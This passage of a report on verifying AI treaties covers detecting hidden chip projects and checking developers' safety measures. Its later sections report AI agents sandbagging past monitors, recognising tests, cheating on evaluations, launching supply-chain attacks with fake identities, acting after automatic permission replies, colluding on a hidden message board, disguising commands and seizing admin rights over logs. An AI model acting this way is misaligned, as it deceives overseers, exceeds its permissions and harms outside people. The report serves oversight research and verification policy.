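| Scher and Thiergart | Strong political support, but violators with a state's resources | Chip counts, cameras and other physical inspections | Secure monitors and a trusted data centre | Less than two years for one add-on monitor; years for most other methods |
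| Baker and colleagues | A state tries to hide the use of thousands of chips over several months | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Secure chips, taps, sensors and trusted computers | No fixed estimate; depends on research |
| Harack and colleagues | Training can be spread out, methods improve quickly, and AI does secret work that a treaty must cover | Verifiable deals to pool resources, but not to regulate work in data centres | Monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data centre | A few years of serious effort |

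The proposals differ on what governments could use first. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence the most readily available methods, and Wasil and colleagues see methods that need no permission as a valuable starting point. Scher and Thiergart rely more on physical inspections, which they think can often substitute for missing technology. They are therefore more optimistic about an early agreement, but they assume it would have strong political support. Harack and colleagues want methods that governments could accept even at sites that do secret work, so they would wait a few years.

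How soon inspectors could verify compliance depends heavily on the rule. With full access to declared sites, they could probably detect a training run that used a third of a large data centre for three months. To enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to detect a run that used less than 1 percent of the same site's capacity, and the best evidence that they could comes from experiments on single chips. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat the equipment. A company could host such a trial on a few thousand chips without waiting for a treaty.

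## Finding undeclared projects

Inspectors could check every declared data centre and still miss an undeclared project. They would have to find it from its traces. Even a secret project needs chips, electricity, a building, money and skilled people, and a larger one needs more of each.

xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, gives a sense of scale. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, it has 200,000 AI chips and an expected capacity of 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip with cooling included. At that rate, 1,000 chips would need 1.5 megawatts, which a large commercial building might use. A project with 100,000 chips would need 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes. But the smaller project could still be a serious violation, since 1,000 H100s would take only about a month to reach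 the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI's researchers have proposed.

The table compares the traces that projects of these two sizes would leave. The staffing entries are rough guesses.

| Trace | Who can observe it | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips missing from the accounts | Chipmakers, customs officers, treaty inspectors | Too few to stand out from errors in the count | About 0.6 percent of the world's stock, which a very careful count might reveal |
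| Power and cooling | Grid operators and the host government; satellites, if the equipment is outdoors | Similar to other commercial buildings | Substations, generators and rows of cooling fans |
| Construction | Satellites, neighbours, building firms | None, if the project uses an existing building | Many months of visible work |
| Purchases | Suppliers, banks, intelligence agencies | About $50 million of servers | About $5 billion of servers |
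| Recruited specialists | Former colleagues, rival employers, intelligence agencies | Perhaps a few dozen | Probably hundreds |
| People who may talk | Journalists, whistleblower offices, foreign spies | Mainly the researchers and their superiors | Also builders, technicians and suppliers |

### Missing chips and suspicious purchases

Accounting for 99 percent of the world's chips would leave about 171,000 H100-equivalents untracked, enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's. As the world's stock grows, the missing 1 percent will amount to more chips.

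Smuggling to China shows how chips go missing, although the smugglers are evading American export controls rather than a treaty. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, cites a report that one smuggler handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 a chip, the price used in the table. Chinese sellers described buying through foreign shell companies and relabelling shipments as tea or toys.

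Investigators can trace some of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough for roughly 270 chips at the smuggler's price. CNAS describes one case in which Singapore authorities arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. A Chinese start-up founder guessed in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s. That guess is weak evidence, but the shipments C4ADS traced are clearly only a small part of the trade.

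American officials have also hidden location trackers in some chip shipments, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. They tracked only shipments already under investigation, so the method is more useful for confirming suspicions than for finding new suspects. Large buyers can also be hard to assess. C4ADS examined Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and found a complicated ownership structure with possible ties to China. Such ties would not show that any chips went missing, but inspectors would need to know who controlled the chips.

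All these methods work best on chips that move after the agreement starts. A state that set chips aside beforehand could have bought them legally.

### What satellites can see

The Federation of American Scientists' study compares satellite images with company and public records for two large sites, Colossus and a 100-megawatt data centre that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The researcher, a trained image analyst, used ordinary daylight photographs, many of them free. An analyst can look for very large flat-roofed halls, substations, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better.

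Images of Khazna's Ajman site taken between May 2024 and November 2025 showed that construction was less advanced than the company had said. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. The steel seems to have neared completion only in August, though according to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

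According to the study, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 by April 2025. Analysts can also count turbines in satellite images. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Estimates of the site's power based on its cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with the published figure of 300.

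These results are good evidence that images can test a claim about a known site, but weak evidence that they can find an unknown one, because the analyst knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists says that satellite images are poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch, since the buildings can look like other large industrial sites. Some data centres have their substations or cooling equipment indoors. Images also cannot show what chips are inside or what the chips are doing.

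The study focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a project would need about 33,000 to 67,000 chips to reach that size. As chips become more efficient, that number will rise. The American "Manhattan Project" that Berg and Ho imagined would use about 0.27 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a project with 100,000 H100-equivalents might need just 27 megawatts.

Satellites are most useful during construction, when the layout of a hall may be visible before the roof goes on. Inspectors who suspect a finished building could check old images of it. Heat-sensing satellites may help with buildings already in use. The company SatVu launched one in March 2026 that can distinguish details about 3.5 metres across. According to the study, it should be able to detect useful heat signatures from buildings, but many legitimate factories also give off heat.

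### Research that needs few chips

A hidden project could do important research without a large data centre. In the 2025 study by Peter Barnett that Scher cites, about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of full speed can do that much work in less than four days. At Colossus's power use per chip, they would draw 12 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

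Such experiments do not produce a frontier model, and their results may not hold in a large training run. Scher cites research by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that several of the most important innovations have different benefits at small and large scales. A team with eight chips could therefore collect many promising methods without knowing which would work in a frontier model.

A small secret laboratory that needed far more chips might try to use a declared data centre, disguising the run as permitted work. Scher suggests that inspectors review the training code at declared sites and look for previously unknown methods. This could stop the laboratory from borrowing a large cluster, but it would do nothing about a state that had hidden a large cluster of its own.

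### Finding the people involved

Scher's catalogue of ways to verify limits on AI research includes eight aimed at covert projects, listed roughly in order of priority.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | Offer secure, anonymous ways to report secret projects, with rewards and asylum for informants' families | A US financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects |
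| Intelligence on known targets | Watch the communications, hiring, finances and chip rentals of people and organisations likely to break the rules | Ordinary intelligence work |
| Intelligence to find unknown targets | Work out who might start a project, then look for signs of one | Searches for secret weapons programmes |
| Interviews | Ask researchers and officials what they have worked on since the ban | The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff |
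| Search warrants and inspections | Search buildings, files and computers | The same convention's challenge inspections |
| Orders from leaders | Declare that secret work is a serious offence even if a superior orders it | In 1973 the CIA's director told staff to report activities outside the agency's charter |
| Lie detection | Screen researchers and officials, and pay for better technology | The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests |
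| Sting operations | Pose as a secret project to catch willing researchers or chip sellers | Police operations against drug dealing and terrorism |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective of these. The regulator in the first row, the Securities and Exchange Commission, has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010 and can draw on the penalties it collects from companies. A foreign government running a secret AI project would probably pay no penalty, so the members of an agreement would have to fund the rewards themselves. An informant might also have to flee, which makes asylum at least as important as money.

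Interviews and warrants depend more on the host government. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee an interview to prevent misconduct. But if that country were running the secret project, the researcher could not safely tell its official. He also suggests having warrants approved by an international judge whom the host country had accepted in advance. That could limit both abusive searches and lenient self-policing, but the host might still learn of a search in time to move evidence.

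Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, so a failed test would justify little more than further questions. Scher does not count orders from leaders as verification in the usual sense, but such orders might encourage officials to refuse secret work, and foreign governments could see that the leaders had issued them.

A project is much more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. If each of them independently had a 0.1 percent chance of telling an outsider in any year, the chance that at least one would talk within a year would be about 10 percent with 100 people and 63 percent with 1,000. Splitting a large project among many small buildings would make it harder to see from above, but more people would probably have to know about it. The true rate could be far lower in a closed state, as the long secrecy of the Soviet Union's Biopreparat suggests.

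Scher notes that AI systems could replace much of a project's staff and are much harder to detect than human researchers. AI may also make human sources both more valuable and harder to run. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will flood intelligence agencies with disinformation and noise, which will make human sources more important. It also warns that security services could use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate.

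A ban would deter many researchers from joining a secret project. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but he calls the figure speculative. The estimate probably applies more to companies and private researchers than to a government project, whose staff would have official protection.

### Why one signal is not enough

Most places that look suspicious will be innocent. Suppose that 1,000 industrial sites could each contain a hidden project, and that one of them does. A test flags the guilty site 90 percent of the time, but also flags 5 percent of innocent sites. On average, it will flag 0.9 guilty sites and about 50 innocent ones (5 percent of 999). The chance that any particular flagged site is guilty is therefore

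0.9 / (0.9 + 49.95) ≈ 1.8 percent.

If a government accused every flagged site, nearly all of its accusations would be false. The share of false accusations falls quickly if inspectors combine several tests of the same quality whose errors are independent.

| Tests a site must fail | Innocent sites flagged, on average | Chance of flagging the guilty site | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
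| One | 50 | 90% | 1.8% |
| Two | 2.5 | 81% | 24% |
| Three | 0.12 | 73% | 85% |

Requiring three positive results makes a false accusation much less likely, but it gives a guilty site a 27 percent chance of escaping detection. Inspectors might therefore look more closely at a site after one positive result, request a visit after two, and make a public accusation only after three.

The tests have to be independent of each other. Heavy electricity use and large cooling towers are not, because an ordinary factory with one will often have the other. If half of the innocent sites that failed the first test also failed the second, the chance that a site failing both housed an undeclared project would be only about 3 percent. A satellite image, a customs record and an informant inside the project make a better combination, because an innocent explanation for one is unlikely to explain the others.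 A government could try to discredit the evidence by planting false reports about innocent sites.

This example also assumes that the list includes the site of the undeclared project. If inspectors choose the 1,000 sites from buildings that look like data centres, further tests of those sites will not find a project in an old warehouse.

### The hidden project in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes in detail how a large hidden project might develop. The scenario, released in July 2026, recommends Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that both countries can audit.

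In one branch of the scenario, China secretly keeps about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.25 percent of the world's total at the start of 2029, which is some 200 million, about 12 times as many as now. The project's estimates allow for much more. A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post by the group, quotes its estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80 percent interval and assumes that China begins a year before the deal. The reader also gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the amount in the branch, though a member of the group replied that this does not yet account for detection. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, assumes that 1.5 percent of chips stay hidden, which is near the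 top of the range.

The AI Futures Project expects even a competent hidden project to be slow, mainly because it would have so little computing power. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be used for AI research and development, 200 times as many as the hidden project would have. Under Plan A, governments would also restrict work on better algorithms and let AI improve mostly through more compute. A hidden project can copy algorithms but not chips, so it would gain less from progress elsewhere. Alexander reports that the group estimates the project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

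A reader objected that the pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, and asked why that year's work should take the hidden project more than ten years. The answer depends on how much compute affects the speed of research. To illustrate (this is not the group's model), suppose that research speed rises with the square root of compute. A project with one two-hundredth of the compute would then take about 14 years to make a year's progress. If speed rises only with the fourth root, it would take less than four years. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much compute limits frontier research, and that earlier studies disagree. The ten-year estimate is therefore plausible but fragile. The AI Futures Project reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and says its team members had different intuitions.

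The group also thinks that outsiders would very likely detect a project of this size. It expects that by 2040, better lie detectors and privacy-preserving monitoring will make governments very confident that no such project exists. It is less sure that a project would be detected without those technologies. One critic of Plan A, who would rather dismantle the chip industry, estimates that if this were done, spies would have a more than 70 percent chance of finding a covert project. The critic adds that most AI chips may fail after about five years, so a project that could not get replacements would shrink. None of these estimates is based on tests of actual detection methods.

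The two sides also disagree about what a smaller project, with 100,000 chips, could achieve. The AI Futures Project argues that such a project would gain little advantage under Plan A, because everyone else would have advanced AI too. It says that during a long shutdown, the same project might improve its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold while others made no progress, and come within a few years of automating AI research. The critic replies that Plan A is more vulnerable. A secretly built AI that was smarter than any other could try to take over the huge data centres and robot industry that Plan A would allow, whereas after a shutdown it would have to build them where others could see.

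Hidden chips would matter more if someone discovered a much more efficient way to build AI. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* considered a version of the agreement in which American and Chinese officials worked inside each other's laboratories and kept new methods secret from everyone else. The two governments, which are also the most capable of running a covert project, would then both know about any breakthrough. If the new method needed only a few thousand chips, either government could use it secretly, and even a nearly complete count of the world's chips would reassure neither.

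## Checking safety measures with the developer's cooperation

A developer can declare every chip it owns, hide no projects and still be careless with its models. Safety measures are harder to check than chip counts because a measure can exist but do little good. If a company reports that it tested a model for hacking skills, an inspector can easily confirm that the test took place. Judging whether it was a good test, and whether the company tried hard enough, takes expertise and much more access.

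The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that a model's measured capability changes when evaluators let it use more computing during a test. A company that wanted its model to look harmless could therefore run a respected test with little computing and report the score truthfully.

### The evidence each measure leaves

| Safety measure | Evidence it leaves | Access an outsider needs |
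|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Scores, and transcripts of what the model did | The model with its safeguards off, plus time and a large computing budget |
| Safeguards against misuse | Refusal rates and records of successful attacks | The product that customers use, then each safeguard separately |
| Security of weights | Access logs, encryption settings and results of trial break-ins | Staff, buildings and internal networks |
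| Monitoring of agents | Alerts, and records of how staff responded | Full transcripts, including the model's reasoning, and permission to plant test cases |
| Rules on training | Training data, code and logs | All of these, and staff who can explain them |

Safeguards against misuse are the easiest for outsiders to examine, because anyone can attack a product that is on sale. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from DSIT, the British technology ministry, the safeguards of every system AISI had tested could be bypassed in some way. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) had grown about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

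A safeguard that blocks most attacks can still be weak against a persistent attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks that hid malicious instructions in outside material such as web pages. If every attack had an independent 0.21 percent chance of working, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so evaluators have to test the defence against people who learn from their failures.

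OpenAI states that it secures Astra by encrypting saved copies and restricting access to them, but customers can't check either precaution by using the model. An inspector could read the access logs and hire people to attempt a break-in. Even if they failed, a more capable intruder might succeed.

To check whether monitoring works, an outsider would have to plant some misbehaviour and see whether anyone reacts. OpenAI says its monitors cover all internal work in which Astra uses tools, and that they alert staff who can stop a job. AISI has a team that tries to defeat the internal monitors of frontier companies, so this kind of check is already possible when the company agrees.

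Rules on training leave the least trace in the finished model. Many models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that leads to an answer, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalised a model during training for writing down such intentions, the model might learn to hide them. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it applied no significant direct pressure of this kind to Astra. An outsider would need the training code and logs to check that claim. Even those might not be enough, because OpenAI found that Astra became much better at controlling its written reasoning during training, and the company does not yet know why.

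### Whether the tested model is the one in use

An evaluator usually tests a model over the internet and has to trust that it is the right one. A dishonest developer could supply a weaker version, and an honest one may keep changing the model after the test. In December 2026, AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Both statements can be true, but in that case AISI's published result did not describe the version customers were using.

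Hashes could solve part of this problem, as they could for training records. MIRI suggests running tests in a protected area of a chip, which would also check that the weights match those the developer trained or deployed. This would expose a substituted model, though MIRI cautions that existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-resourced state.

A model's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools, filters and how long it may work, as well as its weights, so matching weights would not prove that the whole system is the same. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a section to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A check of the weights alone would not distinguish dots from the original product, although an always-on agent has more opportunities to do harm. Evaluators would need a record of the complete configuration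 and a rule about which changes require a new test.

### Why tests cannot set an upper limit

Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools, too little time or the wrong instructions. OpenAI therefore describes its capability results as a lower bound on what its models can do.

AISI's December test shows that evaluators' predictions can be very wrong. AISI staff spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, but its median time was 42.6 hours, according to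 Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An evaluator who stopped each run after 40 hours would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures.

Even these results are a minimum, since AISI said that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them. But Zero Energy was easier in some ways than a real target. It had no security staff to respond, and an error in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The results are therefore strong evidence that the models can attack a hardened network unaided, but weaker evidence of what they could do to a well-defended company.

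Safety training can hide ability too. On a set of 60 questions about the practical skills involved in making biological weapons, Astra scored 63 percent, below the 80 percent that OpenAI uses as a warning level. The score was low largely because Astra refused some questions, and it rose to 90 percent when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. The true figure lies somewhere between the two, and a user who got past the refusals might get more correct answers than the test recorded.

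Repeated testing can put an upper limit on a model's rate of misbehaviour, but only under the conditions of the test. If a behaviour never occurs in n independent runs, its true rate is probably below about 3/n, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no cases would be less than 5 percent. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran Astra 20,000 times on a task where the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause, and found no falsified data. The true rate in that setting is therefore probably below 0.015 percent. In 10,000 runs without the explanation, Astra falsified data 17 times. No comparable formula gives an upper limit on a model's capability, because someone may later discover a better way to use the model.

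A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. To see whether it could detect this, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to evade detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of the deliberate errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it sandbags on its own initiative. But the result removes one of the main reasons for trusting a low score, which is that a monitor would catch deliberate errors.

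### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.5. Astra's figure was 51 percent at the highest setting. Apollo said that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra either way, partly because Astra may have behaved better under testing and partly because Apollo had only three days to test it.

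Making tests more realistic is difficult because models can investigate their surroundings. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

Recognising a test can also make a model's behaviour worse. A model that believes nothing is real may attack targets it would otherwise leave alone, and that belief may be wrong. The system card notes that, in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting without permission.

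Asking a model about its conduct is of limited help. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. When evaluators asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. There may have been more cheating than AISI reported, because the automated monitor that counted it may have missed some.

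### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI let AISI test Astra before its release in September. AISI wanted to know whether the model would attack outsiders while working on an unrelated hacking exercise, as other models had recently done. It gave Astra difficult security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models were simulating the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system.

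Astra sometimes responded with a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others will use. It invented identities to deceive software developers and made useful contributions to win their trust. According to the system card, this happened in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A slight change in wording thus reduced the rate 30-fold, and a developer could truthfully publish either figure.

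AISI's own account, published on 28 September, gives a higher figure. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Neither account explains why the two figures for Astra differ. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the system card appeared, so the later figure may come from different runs.

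The evaluators had more access than a customer would. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests, were off, and AISI could read Astra's raw reasoning in at least some tests. The reasoning showed that Astra often considered whether an attack was within its permitted scope and then went ahead. It also often asked for permission, but sometimes continued after only an automatic reply, even when it had recognised the reply as automatic.

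AISI could not establish whether Astra would do the same outside a simulation. Astra frequently considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes spotted mistakes in them. If it attacks only when it correctly believes its surroundings are fake, the results are much less worrying. The tests also covered a narrow range of misconduct. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research in a separate simulation, but this does not rule out kinds of sabotage that AISI did not test.

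A second set of tests examined whether monitors could still follow Astra's reasoning. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could half the time solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes. The equivalent for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. Astra also complied with AISI's constraints on how it wrote its reasoning 93 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for Sol. Both abilities could help a model evade a monitor. But AISI ran out of time to test Astra as an agent and did not check directly whether Astra evades monitors, so it made no claim about how well monitoring works overall.

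### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The second check investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and is reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine of its researchers in some depth.

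They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of these agents were supposed to exploit a flaw that could not be exploited. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how that program worked.

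METR tested whether its evidence was complete. On the first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search and supplied almost 1,200 more, with some overlap. METR then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Nuclear inspectors use a similar principle. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec 2026) describes how the IAEA compares states' reports with its own inspections and with outside information, so that an omission in one source may show up in another.

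This method works only if the records are accurate, and here the agents under investigation had tried to falsify them. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had disguised as other commands. The disguises METR found were small, obvious experiments. However, before OpenAI copied the message board's contents on 20 July, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed the messages but could not rule it out.

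METR's researchers had six days to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts. They could not read them all, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the analysis, which created another weakness. Sol made errors that METR took some time to notice. The same model accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the incident, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied to protect other agents.

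OpenAI also limited the inquiry. It chose the dates in scope, and METR could request data but not search OpenAI's systems directly. METR could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked or whether the planned repairs were adequate. METR's report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but Hugging Face and others cannot use it to check whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

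METR says outsiders investigating the causes of an incident need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For the most thorough inquiries, it also recommends retraining models without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears, which would require the developer's chips as well as its confidential information.

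### Evaluators who stay, and safety cases

METR's visits suggest what the embedded evaluators promised by Anthropic and OpenAI could add. METR found the gaps in its first collection by working with the data and questioning the people who had assembled it, and by its third visit it could correct mistakes in its earlier drafts. A permanent evaluator could also see decisions before a release, notice when a company shortened a test to meet a deadline, and check that a fix was still in place months later.

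Evaluators who work with a company for a long time may come to depend on its goodwill or adopt its assumptions. They need somewhere outside the company to take complaints.

Evaluators also need a claim to test, and a safety case supplies one. AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. MIRI notes that airlines, oil and gas companies and makers of medical devices already have to produce them. The developer starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not cause a major cyberattack", divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A critic can then challenge a specific step in the argument instead of debating whether the company is responsible in general.

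In the simplest safety case, the developer argues that the model is too weak to do the damage. AISI published a template for making this argument about hacking in November 2024. OpenAI could not use this argument for Astra, which it rates at its highest risk level for cyber capability. It has to argue instead that Astra will not try to cause harm, that safeguards will stop people who try to use it to cause harm, and that monitors will catch what gets past the safeguards.

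OpenAI has not published its full argument. The system card summarises an internal safeguards report, leaving out details that could help attackers. In one published step of the argument, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but says it is confident in releasing it because alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends, show that it respects restrictions more often. However, Astra often recognises when it is being tested, so the results may not reflect how it behaves otherwise. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability. A safety case makes this kind of weakness in the evidence easier to find, but cannot compensate for it.

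### Audits and inspections required by law

AISI and METR depended on OpenAI's consent, but the EU AI Act gives a regulator the power to demand access. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

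Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the developer's ordinary interface or by other technical means, and this can include access to the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

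The Commission could use these powers to obtain most of the evidence in the table above, but the Act does not require it to inspect every model. Some capable models fall below the compute threshold, such as Kimi K2.5 by Epoch's estimate, although the Commission can designate such a model individually. Developers can use a code of practice, whose measures Krawec describes as voluntary, to show that they comply.

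An audit is narrower than an investigation. The auditor compares a company's conduct with a standard and reports any failures. Audits under the White House Accord are voluntary, whereas Illinois's SB 315 is an attempt to require them by law. In either case, a company could fully comply with a policy that is too weak, so a clean audit is better evidence that the company keeps its promises than that its models are safe.

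### Independence and secrets

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits during the investigation, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR also disclosed that its work depends on good relations with developers, and that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. The researchers said this affected judgment calls in the drafting, but they stood by their conclusions.

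A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent inquiry on such restrictive terms. The reader wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom that US accident investigators have after a plane crash, and wanted the law to require this if companies would not agree to it. Investigators would then not have to fear losing a company's invitation. For routine audits, a regulator or a common fund could choose and pay the auditor, so that companies could not look for a lenient one.

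Publicly funded evaluators can also cause accidents. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents live internet access and switched off some safety filters to measure their full ability. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. Such access makes a test more informative but also more dangerous, so a developer can reasonably ask about an evaluator's security before handing over a model without safeguards.

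Developers also want to protect trade secrets, a problem that METR's arrangement with OpenAI partly solves. METR's researchers read unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises and gave the company a private report with more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The public version quotes at most 30 excerpts verbatim and paraphrases others. It opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers cannot see what is missing, but they can learn whether someone who saw it thinks it matters. A regulator could receive the full version in confidence, as the nuclear agency receives states' declarations.

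Rival governments would find this much harder to accept. An American company is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors read its models' reasoning, and the Chinese government would have little reason to trust an American evaluator's assurance. Protected hardware that showed both sides only the results they had agreed to share could help, as it could with checks on chips, but it would lack an evaluator's ability to request more transcripts when the first set looked incomplete.

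## Checking safety measures when development is hidden

AISI and METR could examine OpenAI's models because the company gave them access. When a developer hides its work, outsiders have to rely on what the law makes it report, how its models affect other people, and what insiders reveal. They can learn something about a known company this way, much less about a classified state project, and almost nothing about a project they have never heard of.

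### How late outsiders learn about a known company

In 2026, outsiders learned about several failures in companies' internal work because the models had broken into someone else's computers.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When others found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations | From April | By 30 July | The public on 30 July, three to four months after the earliest breach |
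| An OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | The government on 10 September, after 83 days; the public on 24 September |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | The public on 16 July, from Hugging Face |

The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The date of the attack on Hugging Face comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. KQED reports that the models involved included one that OpenAI had not yet released.

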